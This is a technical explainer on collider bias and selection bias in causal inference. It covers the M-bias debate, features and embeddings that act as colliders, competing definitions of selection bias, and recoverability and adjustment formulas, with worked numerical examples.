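Ding and Miratrix also doubt that pure M-structures are common, because two hidden traits of the same person are rarely independent. They reconsider a dispute between Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin over adjusting for seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Pearl had suggested that attitudes to social norms affect smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to health and safety affect seat-belt use and lung cancer. Ding and Miratrix reply that income and family background probably influence both attitudes, in which case the unadjusted estimate is biased too. If the hidden traits have a correlation of 0.2 and every arrow has a strength of 0.2, adjusting removes nearly 30% of that bias. They conclude that, in linear systems, adjusting for all variables measured before treatment is reasonable except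 in some extreme cases.

### Pearl's reply and later tests

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their mathematics but not their conclusion. He compared the M-bias that adjustment introduces with the confounding bias that arises when the hidden causes are correlated. With strengths and correlations between 0.2 and 0.3, the M-bias is about a fifth to a third as large as the confounding bias. Between 0.6 and 0.7, his formula gives 69% to 92%, although the figures he printed run from 94% to 137%. He considers the two biases comparable. He added that adjustment always increases the bias if the hidden causes are positively correlated but push Z in opposite directions. He saw no reason to assume that this is rare, and advised using a causal model to decide case by case whether to adjust.

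In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) object that Pearl's ratio compares two situations, one with correlated hidden causes and one without. Within a single situation, with every strength at 0.2 and the least favourable signs, adjustment increases the bias by less than a fifth. They agree that negative correlations are common, but the harmful case needs a particular combination of three signs, which they did not find in the published examples of M-bias they examined. In the seat-belt example, both attitudes presumably encourage people to wear a seat belt.

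Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried millions of combinations of positive and negative strengths. For M-structures with correlated hidden causes, adjusting changed the bias by less than 0.05 in 81% of the combinations. It increased the bias by at least that much in 13% and reduced it by at least that much in 6%. For butterfly structures, adjusting gave the smaller bias in 85% of cases. In a model that combined a butterfly with correlated hidden causes, adjusting usually helped, but when it did substantial harm, the average increase in bias was very large. These percentages count every combination equally, so they are not the odds that adjusting will help in a real study. Thoemmes calls the models toys and recommends working from a graph wherever possible.

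All these calculations assume linear relationships, and M-bias can be much larger when relationships are nonlinear. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025) construct an extreme case in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, using two hidden, biased coin tosses. The first coin largely determines who gets the treatment, and the second determines whether the treatment helps or harms. Z records whether exactly one coin landed heads. Adjusting for Z shrinks the estimated average effect from 16 percentage points to 6.

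Despite the dispute, analysts should usually adjust for a variable that probably affects both treatment and outcome, even if it might also be a collider. The case for leaving out a possible collider is strong when it has no plausible effect on either and its hidden causes seem unrelated to each other. Occasionally an analyst has to adjust for a collider to correct for how units entered the dataset.

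### Colliders built from harmless variables

An analyst can also create a collider by combining columns in a dataset. Hahn and Herren (2022), in *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, simulated a treatment and an outcome with two independent binary covariates, here called A and B. A affects only the treatment, raising its probability from 25% to 75%, and B affects only the outcome. The graph contains no confounders, and adjusting for both covariates is harmless.

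They then built two features from the covariates A and B. The first is the smaller of the two values, so it equals 1 only if A and B both do. The second sorts units into three categories: A and B are equal, only A is 1, or only B is 1. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 1,000 units in each run.

| Control variables | Bias | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −3,143 |
| B | 0.00 | −2,352 |
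| A and B | 0.00 | −2,350 |
| Smaller of A and B | −1.72 | −2,967 |
| Three-category feature | 2.50 | −2,798 |

Each constructed feature is a common effect of A and B, since its value depends on both. For instance, in the category where A and B agree, every unit with A = 1 also has B = 1. Treated units usually have A = 1, so within this category they usually have B = 1 too, and the estimated treatment effect includes part of B's effect. The biases are about −17% and 25% of B's effect on the outcome, so their absolute size depends on how strong Hahn and Herren made that effect.

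The log-likelihoods measure how well each model fits the outcome, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. The models with either constructed feature fit better than the model with no controls, because both features carry some information about B. An analyst who chose among these three models by fit would therefore reject the unbiased one and pick the one with the largest bias.

### Learned representations as controls

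Hahn and Herren chose their features by hand, so the simulation does not show how often a trained model produces such features. But they note that neural networks and decision trees combine variables in much the same way. Adjusting for a combined feature is risky when the combination loses information. If an analyst can recover both A and B from the feature, adjusting for it is equivalent to adjusting for both covariates, which is harmless. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models represent text or images, usually compress their input, so there is no guarantee that the original covariates can be recovered from them.

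*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the resulting bias, assuming that adjusting for the original text or image would give the correct effect. Replacing the original with a representation causes two errors, one in the predicted outcome and one in the balancing weight, which for a binary treatment is the inverse probability weight. The bias equals the average of the product of these two errors. It is zero if the representation preserves everything relevant to the outcome or everything relevant to the treatment.

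Their formula also shows why controlling for a constructed feature that keeps only part of the relevant information can be worse than controlling for nothing. In Hahn and Herren's simulation with no controls, the outcome error depends only on B and the weight error only on A. Both errors are large, but they are independent and their product averages to zero. Within the categories of a constructed feature, A and B are associated, so the errors are too.

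A similar problem can occur when a model fails to separate two factors. *Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (2026) considers genetic data with two hidden components. One influences the treatment and is unrelated to the treatment's confounders, while the other is a proxy for those confounders. Adjusting for the second component would improve precision if researchers could observe it directly. But if a learned version of it mixes the two components, that version can act as a collider, and adjusting for it can bias the estimate.

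More data will not solve this, so *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends adding known strong confounders to the representation as separate variables. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) proposes estimating upper and lower limits for the effect instead of a single figure. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also calculate a range. They suggest judging its plausible width by deleting a known source of information, such as the product photographs in a study of prices and demand, and measuring how much the two errors grow.

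These methods address information that a representation loses, so they do not help when the original text contains a collider. For example, if a user's profile lists their friends, an embedding that preserves the whole profile also preserves the friendships, and adjusting for the embedding can create the same M-bias as restricting the study to friends.

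## Is sample selection bias the same as collider bias?

Collider bias and selection bias overlap, but either can occur without the other. An analyst who has data on every unit can still create collider bias by controlling for a collider. Selection can also bias an estimate for the target population without opening any path between treatment and outcome. Many researchers nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably, partly because the standard definitions conflict.

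### Competing definitions

Epidemiologists traditionally defined selection bias by its result, which Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, describes as a systematic difference between the association in a study sample and the association in the population eligible for the study. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) instead defined it by its causal structure, as the bias that arises from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the treatment or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. They showed that volunteer bias, non-response bias, Berkson's hospital bias and several others share this structure. Their definition also covers some regression adjustments in which no unit is missing. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, similarly treat selection into large health studies as conditioning on a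 collider.

*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) defines selection bias as the result of preferentially excluding units from the data. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) summarises the two types that Lu and colleagues distinguished in 2022. Type 1 is the gap between the estimate from the selected units and the true effect in those same units. It can arise when selection restricts the data to one level of a collider or of a collider's descendant. Type 2 is the gap between the true effect in the selected units and the true effect in the target population. It can arise when selection depends on something that changes the size of the effect.

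*Selection Bias Requires Selection*, a 2024 commentary, argues that adding a collider to a regression does not select a sample when no unit is missing, and proposes calling the resulting bias overadjustment bias.

### Collider bias with every unit present

The smallest graph for this case is X → C ← Y, with no selection variable. It fits the earlier example in which an analyst kept all 1,000 documents but controlled for the filter's decision. This is selection bias by the 2004 definition but not by Bareinboim and Pearl's. Either way, the analyst can correct it by removing the control variable.

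### Selection bias without an ordinary collider

In the graph X → Y ← M → S, M affects both the outcome and selection. Suppose a platform shows a warning to a random half of its users before they post. Half of all users are new, and the warning works much better on them. The platform releases a dataset that covers 90% of established users but only 10% of new ones.

| Users | Toxic without warning | Toxic with warning | Change in points |
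|---|---|---|---|
| New | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Established | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Whole platform | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Released dataset | 12% | 6.4% | −5.6 |

The estimate of −5.6 points is correct for the users in the dataset, but it is less than half the effect on the whole platform. This is type 2 selection bias. The warning does not affect selection and shares no cause with it, so S is not a collider between the warning and anything else.

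Hernán (2017), in *Invited Commentary*, acknowledges that selection bias can occur without a collider. Conditioning on a variable that predicts the outcome can cause this bias even if the variable is independent of the treatment, but only when the treatment has an effect. Kenah traces this observation to a hypothetical study that Greenland described in 1977, in which people dropped out for reasons unrelated to their treatment. The risk ratio among those who remained differed from the risk ratio in the full group, unless the treatment had no effect.

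Whether this bias appears can depend on how the analyst expresses the effect. If the warning halved toxicity among both new and established users, from 30% to 15% and from 10% to 5%, the risk ratio would be 0.5 in both the dataset and the platform, but the drop would be 6 percentage points in the dataset and 10 on the platform. An ordinary causal graph can't show which of these measures will be biased. The arrow from M to Y means that M may affect the outcome, but *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* notes that such graphs have no formal way to represent M changing the effect of X.

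### Why randomising the treatment does not prevent selection bias

Randomisation removes every arrow into the treatment, but the treatment can still cause units to leave the study afterwards. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of antiretroviral therapy against AIDS in which side effects make some treated patients drop out. Severe immune damage also makes patients drop out, and it raises their risk of AIDS. Treated patients who remain despite the side effects therefore tend to have healthier immune systems, so the therapy can look protective even if it does nothing.

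Selection and collider bias occur together in the graph X → S ← U → Y. For example, suppose that the platform's warning has no effect on what anyone writes. Half of its users are quick-tempered, and 40% of them post something toxic in the following month, compared with 10% of the others. Of the quick-tempered users who get the warning, 30% stay on the platform, compared with 90% of all other users. With 1,000 users in each group, the results are as follows.

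| Group | Calm users who stay | Quick-tempered users who stay | Users with a toxic post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 450 | 450 | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Warning | 450 | 150 | 105 of 600 (17.5%) |

The warning seems to reduce toxicity by 7.5 points, although it changed nobody's behaviour. This is type 1 selection bias, because the estimate is wrong even for the users who stayed.

The 7.5 points measure a different quantity, which Mathur and Shpitser call the "net treatment difference". It is the average outcome among those who would be in the sample if everyone were treated, minus the average among those who would be in it if nobody were. A platform that only wants a less toxic user base might care about this number, since warning everyone would drive away many of the quick-tempered users, but it is not an effect on any fixed group of people. The estimate has no internal bias for the net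 treatment difference, so Mathur and Shpitser count the whole error as external when the question is about the full population. Lu's classification counts the same error as type 1. They disagree because the treatment affects who is in the selected sample, and each means something different by that sample.

Hernán and colleagues point out that volunteer bias, as they define it, cannot occur if people agree to take part before researchers randomise them, because the treatment then cannot affect who volunteers. But volunteers may still respond to the treatment differently from other people, and randomising them does not remove that type 2 bias.

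In other cases, selection lies on the causal path. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, consider how a civilian's race, as perceived by the police, affects the use of force. Police records cover only people officers stopped. Perceived race may influence who is stopped, and unrecorded circumstances may influence both who is stopped and the use of force. Being stopped is then both a mediator and a collider, like the number of user reports in the earlier moderation example. Restricting the data to stops therefore leaves out part of the total effect and biases even the estimate of the direct effect among people who were stopped.

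A single study can have both types of selection bias. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether breastfeeding reduces asthma at age six, using an Australian study of 5,279 infants. Parents who agreed to take part were more likely to have a child with a history of eczema. If breastfeeding affects asthma differently in those children, the result is type 2 bias. Many families also dropped out before the outcome was recorded. The original analysis allowed for drop-out to depend on breastfeeding and other measured variables. But a family's tendency to seek medical care could affect both drop-out and asthma diagnosis, which would add type 1 bias.

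### The virtual collider

When selection depends only on the outcome, the graph is X → Y → S, and no variable has two arrows pointing into it. But the outcome Y nearly always has other causes that people leave off the graph, so selecting on Y has the same effect as controlling for a consequence of a collider. Bareinboim and Pearl therefore call Y a "virtual collider."

For example, suppose 20% of comments that mention a group are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments, and the difference is causal. A developer keeps every toxic comment and a random 10% of the rest. In this dataset, 71% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 53% of those without, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 19. The odds ratio does not change. The odds of being toxic (toxic comments divided by non-toxic ones) are 2.25 times as high for comments with a mention in both the full population and the dataset.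 *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) uses odds ratios for this reason.

As with control variables, the bias disappears if X has no effect on Y, because Y is then no longer a collider. In the example, if 10% of comments were toxic whether or not they contained a mention, the dataset would show 53% toxic both among comments with a mention and among those without. The overall rate would be wrong, but the dataset would show no false association. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018) simulated studies that use gene variants as natural experiments, and likewise found no bias when selection depended on the outcome and the true effect was zero.

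For this to hold, X must leave the whole distribution of outcomes unchanged, not only the average. Suppose every comment would have a toxicity score of 0.5 without a warning, and a warning lowers half of the scores to 0.3 and raises the other half to 0.7. The average effect is zero, but in a dataset that keeps only comments scoring at least 0.5, the average score is 0.5 without a warning and 0.7 with one.

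The protection also disappears if selection depends on a consequence of the treatment as well. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether oestrogen causes heart attacks. The investigators compare women who have had heart attacks with a comparison group chosen mainly from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against fractures, so the comparison group contains too few women who take it. Oestrogen then seems to cause heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

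### Hidden selection inside a causal model

An analyst often doesn't know what determined selection and so can't draw the arrows into S. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to turn a causal model with a hidden selection step into an ordinary causal model of the selected units alone.

In their example, a car starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. The two parts fail independently, but a mechanic sees only cars that have failed to start. If each part fails in 10% of cars, 19% of all cars won't start. Among those, 47% have only a flat battery, 47% have only a broken starter, and 5% have both faults. The mechanic's model uses these joint probabilities and omits the earlier failure to start. It correctly predicts that replacing every battery would start 47% of the cars in the garage. A model that ignored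 the selection would predict 90%.

The general method follows the same steps. It groups the unobserved causes that selection has made dependent, replaces their original probabilities with their probabilities among the selected units, and removes the selection variable. On the graph, a double-headed arrow then joins the battery and the starter. Such an arrow usually represents a hidden common cause, but here it can also represent hidden selection, or both. An analyst can apply the usual adjustment rules to this graph without knowing which produced the association.

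The resulting model describes only the selected units, so it does not recover effects in the target population. It also generally can't predict the effect of changing a variable that influenced selection. The mechanic can use it to predict what a new battery will do now, but not what would have happened if the owner had replaced the battery before the car failed, because the car might never have reached the garage. In the warning experiment with drop-outs, the treatment influenced selection, so this model could not predict its effect.

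### Which differences change what the analyst has to do?

Some of the disagreement is only about names. The analyst should remove a harmful control variable whether its effect is called selection bias or overadjustment bias. It also doesn't matter whether an outcome that drives selection counts as a collider, provided the analyst allows for the omitted causes. But the definition matters when people use it as a checklist, because someone who looks only for colliders will miss the bias in the released dataset that had too few new users.

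Kenah proposes a test that covers both the traditional definition and the 2004 one. Given a suitable set of measured covariates that also removes confounding, there is no selection bias if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. If we set the treatment, selection is independent of the resulting outcome among units with the same treatment and covariates.
2. If we set the outcome, selection is independent of the treatment among units with the same outcome and covariates.

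The analyst can estimate any measure of the effect under the first condition, but only odds ratios within levels of the covariates under the second. The test leads to different remedies for the graphs above, assuming there is no other bias.

| Graph | Is the estimate wrong for the units in the dataset? | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| X → C ← Y, with no unit missing | Yes, if the analyst controls for C | Leave C out |
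| X → Y ← M → S | No | M, and its distribution in the target population |
| X → S ← U → Y | Yes | U, and its distribution in the target population |
| X → Y → S | Yes, unless X has no effect on Y | An odds ratio, or outside data for other measures |

An analyst who wants conclusions only about the users in the released dataset can ignore M, because the comparison is already correct for them. But in the experiment with drop-outs, the analyst has to account for temper even to learn how the warning affected the users who stayed.

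## When can a selected dataset be corrected?

A selected dataset shows how X and Y are related among the units selected (S = 1), but the analyst usually wants P(y | x) or P(y | do(x)) for the target population. Bareinboim and colleagues call such a quantity recoverable if the graph and the available data determine its value. It is not recoverable if two models that fit the graph can produce identical data but differ in that value, in which case no estimation method can determine which value is right.

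### When the selected data are enough

Without outside data, P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if S is independent of Y given X. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for causal graphs in general, so a single d-separation check determines whether P(y | x) is recoverable. If the independence holds, P(y | x) equals P(y | x, S = 1), which the analyst can estimate directly from the dataset.

Selection on X passes this check. Suppose half of a platform's comments mention a group, and 20% of these are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. A developer keeps every comment with a mention and a random tenth of the others. The two rates in the dataset are still 20% and 10%. Only the overall rate is distorted, rising from 15% to 19%, and the analyst can correct it using the share of all the platform's comments that mention a group.

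Selection on Y fails the check. If the developer keeps every toxic comment and a random tenth of the rest, as in an earlier example, the rates become 71% and 53%.

The check can also fail when neither X nor Y affects selection. Suppose the forum affects both whether a comment mentions a group (X) and whether it enters the dataset (S). Conditioning on X blocks the path S ← forum → X → Y, so P(y | x) is recoverable. If the writer's temper also affects both X and the comment's toxicity (Y), there is a second path, S ← forum → X ← temper → Y. X is a collider on this path, so conditioning on X opens it, and P(y | x) is no longer recoverable from the dataset alone.

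### Why more data do not help

X → Y → S is the smallest graph in which P(y | x) is not recoverable, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove this with two models. In the first, X and Y are independent and each equals 1 half the time. Units with Y = 1 enter the dataset with probability α, and units with Y = 0 enter with a different probability β. Among the selected units, at either value of X,

P(y | x, S = 1) = ½α / (½α + ½β) = α / (α + β)

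In the second model, selection is random, and the share of the whole population with Y = 1 is α/(α + β). This model fits the graph too, because an arrow from Y to S allows an effect without requiring one.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, both models produce a dataset in which 90% of units have Y = 1, but the true share is 50% in the first model and 90% in the second. More rows would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Fitting a more flexible model would not help, and neither would randomising X, since Y would still affect selection.

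Adding an arrow from X to S leaves P(y | x) unrecoverable, because that arrow's effect might be zero. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference (Supplemental Material)* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves the general theorem by constructing a similar pair of models for each kind of open path between S and Y. When Y affects selection through a chain of other variables, the two models' values of P(y | x) get closer as the chain gets longer, but they are never equal. A quantity can therefore be unrecoverable even when the bias is too small to matter.

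### Why the odds ratio can survive

The two models in the proof give Y = 1 different probabilities, but the odds ratio between X and Y is 1 in both. Selection on Y multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by α/β at every value of X, so this factor cancels in the odds ratio, and the analyst can calculate the ratio without knowing α or β. This is why the odds ratio in the comment example stayed at 2.25 after selection.

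The factor no longer cancels if Y's effect on selection depends on X. If the developer keeps only half of the toxic comments without a mention and treats all other comments as before, the odds ratio doubles to 4.5. Bareinboim and Pearl derived a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the odds ratio, and *A simple criterion for controlling selection bias* (2013) gives a d-separation test for it.

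An odds ratio of 2.25 fits toxicity rates of 20% and 10%, but also rates of 71% and 53%. To choose between them, the analyst needs only one outside number, the overall toxicity rate of 15%. Since selection depends only on toxicity, the dataset correctly shows how common mentions are within each class, at 67% of toxic comments and 47% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the toxicity rate among comments with a mention is

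0.15 × 0.67 / (0.15 × 0.67 + 0.85 × 0.47) = 20%

and the same calculation gives 10% for the rest.

### Adding data from the whole population

External data can also describe variables other than the outcome. Suppose the analyst can find a set of variables C that meets these conditions:

1. the selected dataset records C together with X and Y;
2. an outside source gives the distribution of C and X in the whole population;
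3. S is independent of Y given X and C.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) is then recoverable as

P(y | x) = Σc P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

The selected data supply the first factor and the outside source supplies the second. The formula comes from the usual rule for averaging over C, and the third condition lets the analyst replace P(y | x, c) with its value among the selected units. The dataset must contain units at every combination of x and c that occurs in the population.

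The earlier experiment with warnings needs this correction because the released dataset contained too few new users but gave the correct effect within each type of user. If the platform reports that half of its users are new, the analyst can weight the two groups equally, which changes the estimated effect from −5.6 points to the correct −12.

An analyst who can measure every variable with an arrow into S can use those variables as C. Measuring them all is often impossible, but any other set that separates S from Y also works, and one d-separation test shows whether the variables available in both sources contain such a set. Bareinboim and colleagues also considered recovering P(c | x) in stages when there is no outside data on C, and proved that this succeeds only if the formula already works with some other set of variables.

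### Confounding and selection together

A causal estimate has to deal with back-door paths as well. Two sets of variables may remove confounding equally well in the full population, while only one of them also separates S from Y. Correa and colleagues therefore distinguish between covariates that need outside data and covariates that the analyst can take from the selected data. Let Z be all the covariates in the adjustment, T the ones measured in the whole population, and R the rest. Their generalised adjustment formula is

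P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, r, t, S = 1) P(r | t, S = 1) P(t)

where the sum runs over all values of R and T. The formula is correct for every distribution that fits the graph if and only if

1. Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y, and no descendant of such a variable;
2. Z and S together block every non-causal path between X and Y;
3. T separates Y from S once the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y has been deleted.

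In their example, a genetic condition confounds the effect of a drug on recovery. Patients with severe headaches are more likely to go to hospital, and the dataset comes from the hospital. Adjusting for the gene removes the confounding, but the gene is more or less common among hospital patients than in the population. Testing a large sample of the public for it would be expensive, whereas data on headaches are easy to get. The formula needs outside data only on headaches:

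P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, gene, headache, S = 1) P(gene | headache, S = 1) P(headache)

In an invented example, 50% of hospital patients with headaches carry the gene, compared with 10% of those without. Three-quarters of the hospital's patients have headaches, so 40% of its patients carry the gene. Only 30% of the population has headaches. Selection depends only on headaches, so the 50% and 10% figures also hold outside the hospital, and the share of carriers in the population is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. If the drug cures 60% of carriers and 90% of other people, the predicted recovery rate in the population is 83.4%. Using the hospital's 40% share of carriers would give 78%.

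Using more outside data can make a valid adjustment fail. In one of Correa and colleagues' graphs, the adjustment works with outside data on one covariate, but fails if the analyst also replaces the selected distribution of a second covariate with its population distribution. Their algorithm lists every valid combination, so researchers can choose the cheapest one to measure before collecting data.

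Some effects are recoverable even when no adjustment formula works. Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, determine exactly which effects are recoverable in graphs without hidden common causes. For graphs with hidden common causes, they give sufficient conditions for recovery.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse probability weighting can make the same corrections. As *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* explains, if people with certain characteristics have a 25% chance of entering the dataset, each one who enters should count four times. The weighted dataset then resembles the population.

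To do this, the analyst needs to know how the probability of selection depends on the variables that link S to Y. The analyst can't learn this from the selected dataset alone, because it has no units with S = 0. Sometimes the people who built the dataset know the probabilities. A developer who kept every toxic comment and a tenth of the rest can give each harmless comment a weight of 10 and recover the rates of 20% and 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sampling rates come from outside the selected dataset.

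If the selection probabilities are unknown, the analyst can compare the dataset with external data. Correa and colleagues use the weight P(t) / P(t | S = 1), which equals P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | t). In the hospital example, patients with headaches get a weight of 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 and the others get 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. The analyst doesn't need to know what fraction of the population goes to hospital. To remove confounding as well, the analyst multiplies each weight by one over the probability of the patient's treatment given the covariates, estimated within the selected data.

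The model that predicts selection does not have to be causal, but if it omits a variable that affects both selection and the outcome, some bias usually remains. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, it is often unrealistic to expect analysts to know selection probabilities, for example how people's willingness to report their salary varies with the salary. Weighting also cannot represent a group that had no chance of selection, and a group with a very small chance again leads to extreme weights.

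### Simple rules for treatment effects

Mathur and Shpitser consider when an analyst can estimate a treatment effect from the selected sample by itself, adjusting for covariates Z that the treatment does not affect. Their rules use a single-world intervention graph, which redraws a causal graph as if someone had set the treatment to x. In this graph, Y(x) is the outcome that would follow and S(x) shows whether the unit would be selected. Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias*, state the rules as follows:

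1. Y(x) is independent of the treatment given S(x) and Z.
2. Y(x) is independent of S(x) given Z.

If only the first rule holds, the estimate equals the net treatment difference described earlier, which includes the treatment's effect on who is in the sample. If both rules hold, the estimate equals the treatment's effect among units in the general population with the same Z. To get the average effect across the whole population, the analyst also needs the population distribution of Z.

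In the warning experiment where quick-tempered users left, the platform randomised the warning, so the first rule holds. The second rule fails because temper affects both whether users stay and whether they post something toxic. Adding temper to Z satisfies both rules, and the false effect of the warning disappears among users of equal temper.

The rules are sufficient but not necessary. Mathur and Shpitser note that an odds ratio can be correct in some cases where the rules are not satisfied. Mathur and Shpitser exclude covariates that the treatment affects, arguing that adjusting for them is unnecessary and can introduce bias. However, Zhang and Lu describe two cases in which such a variable is the only one that can correct for the selection.

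### A trial in which the analyst needs the collider

In Zhang and Lu's first case, researchers randomly assign a drug meant to prevent malaria. The drug has no effect on malaria, and 40% of people in each arm get the disease. Both the drug and malaria can cause fever. The probability of fever is 10% with neither, 40% with the drug alone, 60% with malaria alone and 90% with both. Of the people with a fever, 90% take a blood test, compared with 10% of those without a fever. The researchers learn who has malaria only from the test.

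The graph contains X → L ← Y and L → S, where L is fever and S is taking the test. Fever is a collider, and restricting the sample to tested people conditions on its descendant, S. The expected numbers below are for 1,000 people in each arm.

| Group | Drug, everyone | Drug, tested | No drug, everyone | No drug, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, fever | 360 | 324 | 240 | 216 |
| Malaria, no fever | 40 | 4 | 160 | 16 |
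| No malaria, fever | 240 | 216 | 60 | 54 |
| No malaria, no fever | 360 | 36 | 540 | 54 |
| Share with malaria | 40% | 56.6% | 40% | 68.2% |

The drug appears to reduce malaria by almost 12 percentage points because it gives fevers to people who don't have malaria, and the fevers bring them in for testing. The tested sample contains 252 people without malaria from the drug arm, but only 108 from the other arm. In Zhang and Lu's simulations, larger trials narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong answer until almost none contained zero.

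Comparing people with the same fever status does not solve the problem, because the useless drug looks protective both in people with a fever and in people without one. Among tested people with a fever, 60% of those who took the drug have malaria, compared with 80% of those who did not. Among tested people without a fever, the figures are 10% and 23%.

But testing depends only on fever, so these four percentages are the same among people who were not tested. If the researchers recorded fever for everyone, they know that 60% of the drug arm and 30% of the other arm had one. They can then average within each arm:

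Drug: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

No drug: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 22.9% = 40%

The averages have to use each arm's own share of people with a fever. The standard adjustment formula instead uses the overall share, 45%, in both arms. That gives 32.5% with the drug and 48.6% without it, a false benefit of 16 points, larger than the error in the uncorrected data.

This refines the usual advice never to adjust for a collider. A comparison that stops within levels of the collider is biased, but averaging over the collider's distribution at each value of the treatment undoes the split, since

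Σl P(y | x, l) P(l | x) = P(y | x)

for any variable L. When nobody is missing, the step is pointless, because it returns the original comparison. When a collider has determined who is missing, leaving it out of the analysis does not remove its influence, and the analyst may need it to reconstruct the full population. The final comparison should not hold the collider fixed.

The correction is the earlier external-data formula with fever as C. It gives a causal effect here because the researchers randomised the drug, which makes P(y | x) equal to P(y | do(x)). The generalised adjustment formula excludes fever because malaria affects it and because the formula would average over fever's overall distribution. Weighting also works. If each tested person with a fever counts 1/0.9 times and each tested person without one counts 10 times, the drug arm has 324/0.9 + 4 × 10 = 400 malaria cases per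 1,000 people, the same as the other arm.

In Zhang and Lu's second case, selection depends on a mediator. A vaccine reduces infections, which cause headaches, but it can also cause headaches directly. Infected people are much more likely to report whether they had a headache. Overall, the vaccine lowers the risk of a headache from 45% to 30%, but among people who report, the difference is only 3 points. Averaging over infection status, using the infection rate in each arm, recovers the full 15-point difference, including the part of the effect that runs through infection.

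Zhang and Lu extend both corrections to observational studies with measured confounders, and also allow hidden common causes of the outcome and the variable behind selection. In this setting, the averaging formula can leave out a variable that affects only the treatment and selection, but their weighting method requires data on it to model selection correctly.

### Regression for continuous variables

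With continuous variables, the analyst can't list every value of C in a table and usually fits regressions instead. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, use the example of a bank that wants to know how income affects loan defaults. The bank sees defaults only for loans it issued, but it may have data on the incomes, jobs, spending and existing loans of a wider population. Unmeasured financial literacy affects both income and default, which creates a back-door path, but in their graph adjusting for a person's job blocks it.

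Repeated regression, an earlier method by Boeken and colleagues, fits a model that predicts default among the issued loans, applies it to the wider population, and regresses the predictions on income. This corrects for selection, but it estimates how often people with a given income default, which still includes the effect of financial literacy.

Hafer and Marx start with the same first regression but treat the other variables differently. For each income, they average over the jobs of the whole population, not only the jobs that people with that income usually have. Spending and existing loans may be consequences of income, so their method predicts these values from income and job. It therefore estimates the effect of changing someone's income. In simulations with both selection and confounding, their method recovered the causal effect, while repeated regression recovered the observational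 relationship. Without confounding, both methods were correct, but theirs was more precise in small samples.

The first regression has to be accurate for people unlike those who got loans. If the bank rejected nearly everyone with a low income, the regression's predictions for low-income applicants are extrapolations. The method also requires the measured variables to account for every link between the bank's decision and default. If a loan officer's impression of an applicant influenced the decision and also reflected something unmeasured that affects default, some selection bias remains.

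### Experiments inside a selected group

Researchers testing a new drug may have no observational records of its use, only an experiment on an unrepresentative group. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) uses twin networks to extend the theory to this situation. A twin network contains two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for what would happen under a chosen treatment. The copies share unmeasured background causes.

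If S in the first copy is d-separated from the outcome in the second, the experiment's result also holds in the population. If they are d-separated only given some variables Z, the analyst averages the experimental results at each level of Z, weighting them by Z's distribution in the population. A result can be recoverable even when treatment and outcome are confounded, and may not be recoverable even when they aren't. He and colleagues also prove that adding an arrow to a graph never makes an unrecoverable experimental result recoverable.

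In a simulated pneumonia trial, severely ill patients have a 70% chance of joining and mildly ill patients have a 30% chance. In the population, where half of patients are severely ill, 81% would recover with the new drug and 60% with the standard one. The trial's figures are 77% and 53%, because too many of its patients are severely ill. Giving severe and mild cases equal weight, as in the population, changes the estimates to 82% and 61%. These are closer to the true values but still differ slightly because of sampling error.

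### Assumptions in place of outside data

Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem covers every distribution that fits the graph, so an analyst who can rule some out may recover more. The econometrician James Heckman's 1979 correction, for example, assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering an average treatment effect under such assumptions. Any two models that the assumptions allow must produce different selected data if they imply different effects, which is the two-model test applied to a smaller class of models.

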